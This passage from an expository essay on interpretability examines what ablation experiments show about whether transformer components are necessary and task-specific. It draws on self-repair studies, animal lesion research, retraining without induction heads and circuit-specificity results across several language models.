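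Other tasks are more useful when the hypotheses make different predictions about them. Addition is therefore a better choice than a French version of the Mary and John prompts, where a component that handles names would probably matter too and a drop would again fit both hypotheses. A task also adds less evidence if it resembles one already tested, since an ablation that ruins French translation will probably ruin Spanish translation.

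### The case for shared machinery

The argument so far treats general-purpose components as false positives. Many people who study brains and networks would object that shared components can perform much of the computation a task requires, so a method that discards them will give a false account of how the task gets done.

The psychologist Al Bregman argued this in *Re: The Auditory Continuity Illusion* (2005), a message to a mailing list for hearing researchers. He imagined Klingon scientists from *Star Trek* studying a computer as it calculates an analysis of variance, a statistical test that compares the averages of several groups. They use the subtraction method, which is common in brain imaging. They record activity during the calculation, subtract the activity during carefully chosen control tasks, and are left with a single region, A, which they conclude performs the analysis. But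 the analysis also uses hardware for adding, multiplying, comparing and moving numbers, which is spread across the machine. Bregman thought it more accurate to say that a large part of the computer calculates the result. The subtraction had removed most of the mechanism from the result because the control tasks used it too. He thought studies of brain damage had the same problem.

Li and Subramani raise a similar possibility about their own test. Treating overlap between circuits as a fault assumes that different tasks should have different circuits. Training may instead give a model reusable operations, such as retrieving an item from earlier in the prompt or linking an object to its colour. A model that learns a new task from a few examples in its prompt is probably applying such operations to new material, and this reuse may be partly why models generalise at all.

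In 1958 the medical statistician Joseph Berkson made the mistake that Bregman warned about. He doubted that smoking caused lung cancer, partly because smokers also died more often of many other diseases, and he suspected that such a broad association reflected something wrong with the studies. The association was broad because tobacco smoke damages many organs, so its effect on the heart was no reason to doubt its effect on the lungs.

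X in the table may likewise perform some operation that choosing a name requires. But anyone who defends X this way concedes that the drop on names did not reveal a mechanism specifically for names. They are now claiming that X performs an operation several tasks share, and the drop does not identify that operation.

The new claim also needs evidence from other tasks, perhaps more than the old one did. In Bregman's computer, removing the adder would disrupt the analysis of variance and the payroll, but the machine could still display a stored photograph. Removing the power supply would prevent all three. To show that a component is like the adder, a researcher has to say what operation it performs, predict which tasks use that operation, and check that removing the component doesn't impair the others. The four tasks in the table do not settle this for X, because all four might involve retrieving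 something from the prompt or from memory.

Li and Subramani describe a 2024 study in which Jack Merullo and colleagues compared two circuits in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small. One circuit handled the Mary and John task, and the other handled questions about the colours of objects listed in the prompt. The circuits shared 78 per cent of their attention heads. Merullo and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the tasks share an algorithm, which is plausible because both require the model to pick out an item mentioned earlier. But as Li and Subramani point out, overlap alone cannot distinguish a shared algorithm from heads that every task needs. If the tasks do share an algorithm, ablating the common heads should leave performance on some unrelated task largely intact.

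Researchers can sometimes find evidence that a shared component contributes to a task even when ablating it also damages other tasks, and Woodward's dial helps explain how. If someone altered the computer's adder so that every sum came out one too high, she could calculate in advance how the analysis of variance would go wrong. Lowering the supply voltage would not produce such predictable errors, and at some point the machine would crash. The equivalent experiment on X would be to patch in its output from many other prompts. If the model then chose whichever name the other prompt called for, the researcher would have good reason to say that X carries information about the name, even though ablating X also ruins translation.

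## The case that necessity depends on what else could do the job

Testing the model on translation and addition shows how far the damage from an ablation spreads, but not whether the model had another way to choose the name. On a third view, calling a component necessary means that no alternative can do the job without it, so the claim is incomplete until the researcher says which alternatives she counts and what she holds fixed.

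Suppose the payroll office's building has a diesel generator that starts automatically when the mains fails. A tester who cuts the mains sees no drop in payslips. If a caretaker has to start the generator by hand, the same test stops payroll for an hour. If the tester drains the fuel tank first, payroll stops until the mains comes back. She would give three conflicting answers about whether payroll needs the mains, each true of the arrangement she tested.

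### The probability of necessity

Courts often ask whether a harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. In *Causality* (2000), Judea Pearl expressed this question as a probability:

PN = P(Y_x′ = y′ | X = x, Y = y)

Here x means that the suspected cause was present and x′ that it was absent, while y means that the outcome occurred and y′ that it did not. Y_x′ is what the outcome would have been without the cause. The probability of necessity, PN, is the share of cases with both the cause and the outcome in which the outcome would not have occurred without the cause. For a network, the cause is the intact component and the outcome is a right answer, so PN covers only inputs that the intact model gets right.

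Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 inputs correctly, and 60 after an ablation. PN is the number of answers that went from right to wrong, divided by 90. The two totals don't reveal that number, but they limit it. At least 30 answers must have gone from right to wrong, and at most 40 can have, because only 40 were wrong afterwards. So

30/90 ≤ PN ≤ 40/90

or between 33 and 44 per cent. Jin Tian and Pearl derived general bounds of this kind in 2000. The lower bound is exact if the ablation never turns a wrong answer into a right one.

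The fall from 90 to 60 shows that at least one third of the solved inputs needed the component, in this model with its other weights frozen and with this replacement value. It is not evidence that the rest needed it. At least 50 of the 90 were still solved after the ablation, so "necessary for the task" would be accurate for only a minority of them.

The necessity score that Barez and colleagues propose is also one third here, because for accuracy it equals the lower bound on PN. Some American courts have used the same arithmetic in lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, where a claimant must show that the product more likely than not caused the illness. They have accepted a doubling of the risk as enough, since PN is then at least one half under the usual assumptions. By that standard, accuracy would have to fall from 90 to 45 before a researcher could say that the component was more likely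 than not necessary for a randomly chosen solved input.

### Running the same input twice

A researcher who has the network needs no such bounds, because she can run it twice on each input and compare the answers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) give the formal reason in *The Hydra Effect*, where they treat a language model as a structural causal model. In such a model, each variable has a function that determines its value from the values of other variables. The input comes from outside and determines every activation. An intervention replaces one function with a constant and leaves the others unchanged.

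No hidden factor varies between the runs, so she can count exactly how many of the 90 right answers turned wrong. For any one replacement value, PN is that count divided by 90.

Joshi and colleagues are more cautious. They write the claim that a set of components S is necessary on an input x₀ as

y with h_S set to 0, on x₀ ≠ y on x₀

where h_S stands for the activations of S and y for the model's output. They argue that this claim needs a structural model which states what stays fixed, and they consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

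That seems too pessimistic for the formula as written, because the network's own code is a structural model and anyone with the weights can compute both sides. But calling a component "necessary" leaves out choices already built into the formula. One is to use zero as the replacement. McGrath and colleagues instead used activations from 15 other prompts for each input, and an answer might stay the same under some of those replacements and not others. Another choice is to let the later layers respond to the change. Joshi and colleagues are right that researchers have to state such choices and that uniqueness is a further claim, which requires ruling out other pathways within some defined class.

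No rerun can prove that a component is necessary for a task, because the claim also covers models that nobody has trained yet. A single retrained model that does the task without the component refutes the claim. Even if several retrained models fail, another might succeed with more data or a better training method.

Sometimes the architecture, rather than an ablation, proves that a component is necessary. In a standard transformer, information can move between token positions only through attention. Without any attention heads, the model would have only the word "to" and its position to work with at the end of the Mary and John prompt, so no amount of training could teach it to choose the right name. Attention as a whole is therefore necessary at the task level, but this doesn't prove that any particular head is.

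### How later layers make up for an ablation

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues were working out the circuit for the Mary and John prompts in GPT-2 small. They found several heads that attend to the right name and copy it to the output, and called them name mover heads. When they ablated these, heads in later layers that had contributed little before began to copy the name instead. They called these backup name mover heads.

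Measuring this sort of compensation requires two numbers for each component. The first is the direct effect, which is how much the component's own output adds to the logit of the right token. A researcher can calculate this because the final residual stream is a sum. The second is the total effect, which is how much that logit changes when the component is ablated and the later layers have reacted.

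McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation removes the component's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. They tested a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed more to the answer, and some late MLP blocks that had been suppressing the leading answer suppressed it less. The other attention layers hardly changed.

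The researchers named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads, though they note that it is only partial on average. DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network during training and so forces it to cope with missing parts, which means dropout can't explain the compensation.

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of models and used ordinary text in place of a narrow set of prompts. For Pythia-1B, an open research model with about a billion parameters, they used a million tokens of its own training data. They defined

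self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit. Ablating it removes that contribution, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

The same head on the same input can be necessary or not, depending on whether a later head is allowed to compensate for its ablation. Suppose the right token leads its nearest rival by 0.4 logits before the ablation, the rival's logit doesn't change, and one later head does all the compensating. If the researcher lets the later head respond to the ablation, the right token still leads by 0.2 and the answer is still correct. If she freezes the later head at its output from the intact run, the right token falls 0.1 behind and the answer is wrong.

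The philosopher David Lewis used an example with this structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so her throw was not necessary. Most people still say that she broke the bottle. In *Actual Causality* (2016), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern accounts for this judgment by letting the test hold some facts as they actually were, including the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw. Freezing the later heads applies the same test to a model, and it can show that a component produced an answer that the model would have reached without it.

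### What the repair consists of

Rushing and Nanda found that the backup name movers, despite their label, also move names on ordinary text when nobody has ablated anything. These heads also start moving names when researchers feed them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Both groups seem to respond to the same signal, but the name movers come earlier and usually act on it first and remove it.

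Rushing and Nanda offer a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, which they acknowledge is speculative. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer corrects errors that remain in it. If one head doesn't correct an error, the error stays in the stream and a later head can correct it. They also give evidence against applying this everywhere, including an informal observation that later components don't seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads, which copy repeated text.

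Other kinds of self-repair involve no second route to the answer. An early component might add 1 to a logit, and a later one might respond by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Ablating the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula counts the other 0.7 as self-repair, but no other component has taken over the early one's work. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and traced much of it to small groups of MLP neurons, which differed from prompt to prompt.

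Some of the repair comes from simple arithmetic. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size, in a step called LayerNorm. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda write the effect, for a head with nothing but LayerNorm after it, as

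Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation. If the right token's logit is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the head's direct effect was 0.5, then Δlogit is 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21. A 2 per cent change in the divisor has made up for more than half of the loss. In practice, they estimate that LayerNorm restores around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they warn against treating the figure as precise.

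This kind of repair can't restore a correct answer, because the division scales every token's logit by the same factor, apart from fixed offsets, and so doesn't change which token comes first. A researcher who measures logits will therefore see self-repair that has no effect on the number of correct answers. Self-repair is evidence of an alternative route only if she also finds out which later component changed and what it now contributes.

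### Missing drops and partial drops

Self-repair weakens the case for calling a component necessary when removing it lowers performance, and equally for calling it irrelevant when performance holds steady. Kadem and Zheng note that two redundant components can each look unimportant until a researcher removes both. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about features, the simpler directions into which researchers break down a model's activations.

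A clear example from neuroscience is the control of saccades, the quick eye movements that shift our gaze. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus each connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. According to *Methods matter*, a review of ways to disable parts of animal brains, an animal that loses only one of these structures has temporary trouble making saccades, while an animal that loses both has lasting trouble.

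Ablating components in pairs would catch many such cases in a network, but the number of combinations grows quickly with group size. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Researchers can test only a fraction of the combinations in a large model, so they need some idea of where the alternative might be.

A partial drop is also hard to interpret. In the example above, the logit fell by 0.2 although the head had been supplying 0.5, so the drop understates what the head did. It also doesn't measure how necessary the head is for the task, because the remaining loss may only mean that the repair was incomplete. Rushing and Nanda also found that later components sometimes perform worse after an ablation, which they call downstream breakage. The drop then includes those failures and can overstate what the ablated component did.

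Even for a single head, the amount of repair varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it was negligible, and on others it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. An average over a million tokens hides this variation, which is another reason to check inputs one by one before calling a component necessary.

Rushing and Nanda do not conclude that circuit research is hopeless. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate of their importance will usually leave them near the top of the list. This is a fair defence of using ablation to find components, though borderline ones may still be misclassified. It does not justify using the size of the drop to measure how necessary a component is.

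### Skills that survived a lesion

Animal brains complicate the question because, unlike frozen networks, they keep changing after damage. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) compared sudden silencing with permanent destruction of the same brain areas, using learned skills whose practice the researchers could control.

Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. The researchers then injected 100 nanolitres of muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats, on the side opposite the preferred paw. The share of successful presses fell sharply and the paw movements became disordered. Two of the rats later received larger volumes and earned no rewards.

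In an earlier experiment, members of the same laboratory had destroyed a much larger part of the motor cortex in other trained rats. Those rats still had the skill when tested 5 to 10 days later. One rat that went through both procedures performed badly after the weakest dose of the drug but normally 10 days after its motor cortex was destroyed.

Otchy and colleagues found a similar contrast in zebra finches. A region called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the bird's song. Five birds injected with muscimol in Nif sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of juveniles. Injections slightly above Nif had no such effect, so the drug probably had not leaked into HVC. Yet when the team destroyed Nif in five birds, their songs were close to normal when they sang again two days later.

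To find out what had happened in those two days, they recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on the same side of the brain. They analysed the four birds, out of 11, that had lost more than 80 per cent of Nif. Activity in HVC collapsed at once, and some of the first songs were badly disrupted. The song had reliably recovered by the second day, and by the third the pattern of activity in HVC differed from the original by no more than the normal drift in recordings.

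The rats had not practised between the lesion and the test, and both skills returned in their old, individual form, so relearning is unlikely to explain the recovery. Otchy and colleagues simulated HVC as a chain of neurons, each of which triggers the next. Without input from Nif, many cells no longer reached firing threshold and the song broke off early. When they let each cell adjust its own sensitivity, the chain recovered. They call a circuit like Nif permissive for the song, meaning that other circuits rely on its activity but not on information or computation from it. An instructive circuit would supply something that the rest of the system lacks.

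The evidence for this mechanism is better in birds than in rats, whose relevant circuits nobody had mapped, but the bird evidence comes from only four animals and a simulation. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, a later study of reversible silencing, warns that recovery after a lesion is ambiguous in general, because the lost area may never have been directly involved or another area may have compensated for it. The finches fit the first explanation fairly well, although HVC did have to recalibrate.

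Both experiments gave correct answers, because a finch needs Nif to sing properly on the day it loses Nif but not the following week. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, reports that deficits are often worst soon after an inactivation and then change over a long period, so an area's apparent importance depends on when it is measured. The neuroscientist Karl Deisseroth similarly said of the finch and rat results that any single manipulation may show only one piece of the picture (Reardon, 2015, *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*).

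A transformer's self-repair happens within a single run, and its weights do not change afterwards. An ablated model therefore stays like the finch in its first hour, however many prompts a researcher tries. To see the equivalent of the finch's second day, the researcher has to train the ablated model.

### Training a model with less reason to copy

Induction heads are a good test case. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Once "the Dursleys" has appeared in a *Harry Potter* novel, an induction head can help a model complete the name the next time. Catherine Olsson and colleagues observed in 2022 that these heads form suddenly during training, at about the time models get better at using their context. They proposed that the heads drive a wide range of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the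 prompt.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training two models with about a billion parameters each, from the same starting weights and on the same 41.7 billion tokens. One learned in the usual way. For the other, they ignored the model's error on any token that an induction head could have predicted by copying, meaning the second token of a neighbouring pair that had appeared earlier in the text. This removed 31.7 per cent of the tokens from the training signal. They called the method Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once.

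As intended, the Hapax model was worse at copying. Its accuracy on repeated sequences of random tokens was 66 per cent lower, in relative terms, than the ordinary model's. A control model, trained with the same number of positions ignored at random, showed that the smaller training signal did not cause the drop. After 5,000 training steps, the control model's accuracy was 93.5 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model and 13.3 per cent for the Hapax model.

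Şahin and colleagues then tested both trained models on 34 tasks in which the model has to produce the answer itself, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". Average accuracy was 20.6 per cent for the ordinary model and 19.5 per cent for the Hapax model. In some tasks, though, the right answer appeared among the examples, so a model could get it by copying. When they excluded such examples, the ordinary model fell to 15.1 per cent and the Hapax model scored 22.1 per cent. The Hapax model did better on 26 of the 28 tasks with a statistically significant difference.

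These results are strong evidence against the idea that a model must go through the usual sudden growth of induction heads before it can learn such tasks. They don't show that a model could learn them without any induction heads. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads passed a threshold for strong induction-like attention at some point in training, compared with one in the Hapax model. The Hapax model still had weaker induction heads, although six of its ten strongest lowered the probability of the token they attended to.

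A harsher version of the method, which also ignored near-repetitions and so removed 52.5 per cent of the tokens, gave less clear results. With copied answers excluded, it beat the ordinary model on 16 tasks and lost on 10. Accuracy was low throughout. The main comparison used only one training run per model, but Şahin and colleagues saw similar trends in two supplementary runs and in a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters.

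The experiment also doesn't contradict any ablation result. Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova reported in 2025 that ablating a small share of induction heads sharply reduced models' ability to continue abstract patterns, and called the heads "an essential mechanism" for pattern matching. That could be true of the models they tested even if other models can learn from examples with far weaker induction heads. Şahin and colleagues found that another kind of head, which carries information about which task the examples illustrate, still developed and remained causally important under Hapax.

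### Whether a retrained model counts

Someone who ablates heads to understand GPT-2 small can reply that a retrained model is a different model. A diesel engine runs without spark plugs because it ignites its fuel by compression, but a petrol engine still needs them. Similarly, we can learn from the Hapax model how one network learned to do without much copying, but little about how an ordinary network names the capital of Egypt.

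This reply is correct for claims about a particular set of weights, and it would apply equally to models trained without attention sinks, the early tokens that receive much of many heads' attention. But the diesel engine does refute the claim that *driving* needs spark plugs, and "induction heads are necessary for in-context learning" is a general claim of that kind. A researcher who rejects the evidence from retraining therefore has to give up the general claim and conclude from the ablation only that these heads are necessary in this model.

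The ablated model also differs from the original. Rushing and Nanda point out that an ablation can produce internal activations that no input would ever produce, so the network was never trained to handle them. Retraining without the component avoids this problem but doesn't keep the other weights, as ablation does. Neither is the only legitimate way to imagine the model without the component.

Many cases also fall between frozen weights and training from scratch. An engineer might delete a few heads and train the same model for another hundred steps. If the skill comes back that quickly, most of what the model needed for it was probably still there. If the skill takes as long to return as it took to learn originally, the deleted heads probably held more of it, although the remaining heads could still learn the job. The engineer needs to compare the recovery time with that of a model that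 lost the same number of random heads, since any deletion may take some training to overcome.

When someone deletes a component to remove a dangerous ability, whether the model can regain that ability through further training matters more than the initial drop in performance. They could claim that no copy of the edited model regains the ability within 1,000 steps of training on a stated set of data. They can test this only for the training methods they try, but a critic who suspects that the model has another way to do the task could refute the claim by training a copy that regains the ability within those limits.

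## Does ablating one task's circuit spare other tasks?

The earlier table for components X and Y used invented scores, but Li and Subramani measured real ones for whole circuits on six tasks and five models. When circuits were built from attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating another task's circuit lowered performance on a task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit. Ablating the task's own circuit did much more damage than ablating another task's when the circuits were built from individual neurons.

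Two of the tasks require calculation: adding two-digit numbers ("Compute: 47 + 63 =") and evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)". In two more, the prompt contains the answer. These are the Mary and John task and CopyColors, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object that the prompt has just described. The last two are the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science exam questions. The models were Qwen3-4B and two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, one base and one trained to follow instructions.

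### From 1,000 prompts to one circuit

Patching every neuron in turn would take hundreds of thousands of runs for each prompt, so Li and Subramani estimated the effects instead. One of their methods, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), multiplies the change in each component's activation between a clean prompt and a corrupted one by the sensitivity of the right answer's log-probability to that activation. The sensitivity can vary between the two prompts, so the method averages it over five points between them. The other method, relevance patching (RelP), does the same kind of multiplication but calculates the sensitivity using rules designed to better approximate the effect of a real patch.

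They scored all heads and MLP blocks on 1,000 examples of each task and kept the top 10 per cent for each example. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept on at least half of its examples. These circuits are coarse because a single MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so they repeated the procedure with individual neurons. They then set the output of every component in a circuit to zero and measured accuracy on new examples.

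This procedure does not favour components that matter for one task over components that matter for all of them, so a block that ranks in the top tenth on every prompt will enter all six circuits.

### Two scores for the same circuit

The necessity score that Li and Subramani use compares each circuit with a matched random set from the rest of the model:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

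Suppose a model gets every addition problem right, 80 per cent right without the random set, and 10 per cent right without the circuit. The circuit's necessity score is (80 − 10)/100, or 0.7. If accuracy without the random set were 15 per cent instead, the score would be 0.05, even though ablating the circuit would do the same damage. Something similar happened in OLMo-2-1B, a smaller model with only 272 heads and blocks. Late in training, ablating random components hurt its performance on CopyColors as much as ablating the circuit did.

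To measure specificity, they kept the task the same and changed the circuit:

specificity gap for task A = (drop on A without A's circuit) − (average drop on A without each other task's circuit)

In the addition example, ablating the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 90 percentage points. Suppose ablating the circuit for names lowers it by 85 points, and ablating the circuit for science questions lowers it by 95. Those two drops also average 90, so the gap is zero, and the addition circuit has a necessity of 0.7 but no specificity. If the other two drops had been 20 and 30 points, the gap would have been 65.

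Quirke's subtraction instead keeps the ablation the same and compares tasks, so a component can look specific merely because the target task breaks easily. The specificity gap avoids this problem because both of its terms measure performance on the same task. But circuits differ in size, and removing a large one usually does more damage than removing a small one, whatever the task.

### What happened to the other tasks

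The table gives averages over the five models and six tasks, except for reuse, where it gives medians. Reuse is the share of a single example's top-ranked components that are also in the task's circuit.

| Circuit made of | Search method | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 | 78.4% |
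| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 | 3.9% |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 | 4.5% |

On average, ablating another task's coarse EAP-IG circuit lowered performance on a task by only 0.7 points less than ablating the task's own circuit. These circuits would satisfy most researchers who test for necessity, because on most tasks ablating them did far more damage than ablating random components, and largely the same components came up across examples.

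The coarse RelP circuits seem a little more specific, but nearly all of their gap comes from the two Gemma models, where it averaged about 13 points. In the other three models the gap was between −1.0 and 1.1. These circuits also had low necessity, meaning that ablating them was not much worse than ablating random components. A small gap between two such ablations is weak evidence for or against specificity.

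Neuron circuits were much more specific, and differences in size do not explain this. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for the ARC challenge questions has about 170 neurons, while the circuits for the other five tasks average about 2,600. Ablating the ARC circuit reduced the model's accuracy on those questions by more than half, while ablating the other circuits reduced it by less than a third. When Li and Subramani enlarged the circuits by taking the top 30 per cent of neurons on each example instead of the top 10, the gap narrowed to 18.1 points for EAP-IG and 14.8 for RelP.

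However, the low reuse limits what a neuron circuit can explain. On a typical prompt, about 96 per cent of the top-ranked tenth of neurons were outside the task's circuit. Ablating the circuit may therefore disable the task without showing much about how the model does any particular example.

These results do not depend on using zero as the replacement value. Replacing each component's output with its average on corrupted prompts gave gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for coarse circuits, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neuron circuits. Necessity hardly changed for the coarse circuits.

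### Logic, names and addition

Logic was the only task on which both coarse and neuron circuits had low necessity. Four of the five models got only 57 to 72 per cent of the expressions right, where guessing true or false would give 50, so ablation had little above-chance accuracy to remove. The coarse circuits still recurred reliably across the logic prompts, so a circuit's consistency does not guarantee that it matters.

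Ablating the neuron circuit for the Mary and John task left accuracy unchanged. A follow-up experiment in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Li and Subramani ablated features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. These autoencoders are separate networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across the names prompts also left accuracy unchanged. But ablating the top-ranked features for each prompt separately lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, which makes it at least 100,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt.

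On the other tasks, feature circuits behaved much like neuron circuits. Their average specificity gap was 28.3 per cent of the intact model's accuracy, compared with 29.7 per cent for neuron circuits and −0.2 per cent for coarse circuits in the same model. Feature circuits needed only about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits.

For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani separated the components shared by both circuits from those in only one, and ablated each set alone. For most tasks, ablating the components unique to a task hurt other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was the exception among the coarse circuits, since ablating its unique components reduced accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and by 25 per cent on the other tasks.

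Some heads and blocks may well matter mainly for arithmetic. But chance accuracy differs between tasks, which weakens this comparison in a way the specificity gap avoids. A damaged model can still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, but it will almost never guess a sum correctly.

### Why the random control misses the problem

As X showed earlier, a component that every task relies on easily passes a matched random control, because random sets rarely contain such components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 of the 700 heads and blocks belong to the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, so a component picked at random has a 2.4 per cent chance of being one of them.

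Of those 17 components, 14 are MLP blocks. The model has only 28 MLP blocks, so one chosen at random would be shared half the time. But Li and Subramani drew each random control set from outside the circuit, which excluded the 17 shared components because they are in every circuit. This rule is sensible, since a control that contained half of the circuit would make the circuit look unimportant. It also means that the necessity score always compares a set that includes all the shared components with one that includes none.

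Researchers can catch this problem by using a control made of components that matter just as much, but for something else. Other tasks' circuits roughly fit that description, which is why the specificity gap gives such a different result from random controls. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), Huang found that five heads in GPT-2 small beat every random control but still failed to show specificity.

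Sometimes a matched random control isn't possible. The circuit sizes that Li and Subramani report imply that the EAP-IG circuit for addition contains all 28 MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-3B and 24 of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B. That leaves too few MLP blocks for a random set with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, and they do not explain how they handled this. If the control consisted mostly of single heads, ablating it probably did too little damage, which would inflate the necessity score. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a similar obstacle in Pythia-2.8B. Its group of heads included 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so no group made up of other heads could match it layer by layer.

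### Shared blocks and shared computations

Two tasks can use the same MLP block without using the same computation. Results for neurons suggest that this is common. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. Coarse EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the overlap between neuron circuits was never above 0.19, except between the two sets of ARC questions.

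The low specificity of coarse circuits in the Gemma models is unsurprising, because their EAP-IG circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks and include most of the blocks in the model. The circuits for logic and names were identical. Removing nearly every MLP block would probably ruin any task. The Llama and Qwen circuits contain many more heads and overlap less, yet their specificity gaps were also small, between −0.6 and 2.7 points, so the main result doesn't depend on Gemma.

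The search method is probably part of the explanation too. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, which is less than the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. EAP-IG may rank some of the shared components highly on almost any prompt.

Li and Subramani examined only the three attention heads among the 17 components that all six tasks share in Llama-3.2-3B. One gives 76 per cent of its attention to the beginning-of-text token, a typical attention sink. Another, in layer 15, attends heavily to the words and numbers that the task is about. It gives 34 per cent of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47 per cent to "true" and "false" in logic problems, and 47 per cent to the names in the Mary and John prompts. This head may perform an operation that all three tasks reuse, such as retrieving those words and numbers, but attention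 patterns alone are poor evidence of what a head does.

### Ablations that spared other tasks

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They also studied Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoders, but they looked for groups of features that represent a single concept, such as China, or a single relation, such as "capital city of", rather than for one circuit per task.

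For each prompt, they took the five most active features at every token in every layer. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. Then they discarded every feature active on more than 1 per cent of tokens in a large body of text, and treated each connected cluster that remained as a group.

Ablating these groups often changed one part of an answer without affecting the rest. The intact model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97 per cent when asked for the capital of China. Without the China group, its top answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome. The model could still name capitals, but it no longer matched them to the country in the question.

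Deng and colleagues then tested whether ablating groups from one task affected the other tasks. The intact model answered every question correctly on all three tasks. The table shows the percentage it got right after ablation. When the ablated group came from the task being tested, they left out questions about the concept and relation they had removed.

| Source of the ablated groups | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
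|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Word translation | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Verb transformation | 73 | 64 | 63 |

Ablating country or translation groups had little or no effect on the other two tasks. But ablating verb groups, identified using prompts that asked for past tenses, antonyms and the like, made the model worse at both country facts and translation. Performance fell about as much on translation as on the other verb questions.

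How the groups were selected may explain part of this difference. For countries and translation, Deng and colleagues kept only the features that appeared for a concept or relation in different contexts. For verbs, they combined several groups identified separately for each prompt, which may have included unrelated features. Ablating the same number of random features would help show whether the effects of ablating the verb groups are specific to those features.

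Their steering experiments followed the same pattern. They ablated one group and amplified another, for instance removing China and adding Nigeria, to see whether the model would answer as though the question had been about Nigeria. This worked 96 per cent of the time for countries, but only 48 per cent for verbs. In Woodward's terms, the country groups work more like a tuning dial than an on/off switch, and this is better evidence of their function than a drop in accuracy.

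The study doesn't contradict the results for coarse circuits. Before testing for specificity, Deng and colleagues excluded features that are active in many contexts, since these are the most likely to be general-purpose. In preliminary experiments, ablating such features made the model's output incoherent. They showed that a careful researcher can find groups of features whose removal spares other tasks, but not that removing whatever matters for a task will usually spare the others.

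*Weight Patching* (2026) supports the view that specificity appears at a finer scale. It compared six instruction-following tasks by restoring components as well as ablating them. Restoring 2,000 neurons that mattered for one task usually helped that task the most. The tasks used partly different neurons but were organised similarly, with heads mainly gathering and routing information and neurons storing it and carrying out the instruction.

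### Whether reuse is how models generalise

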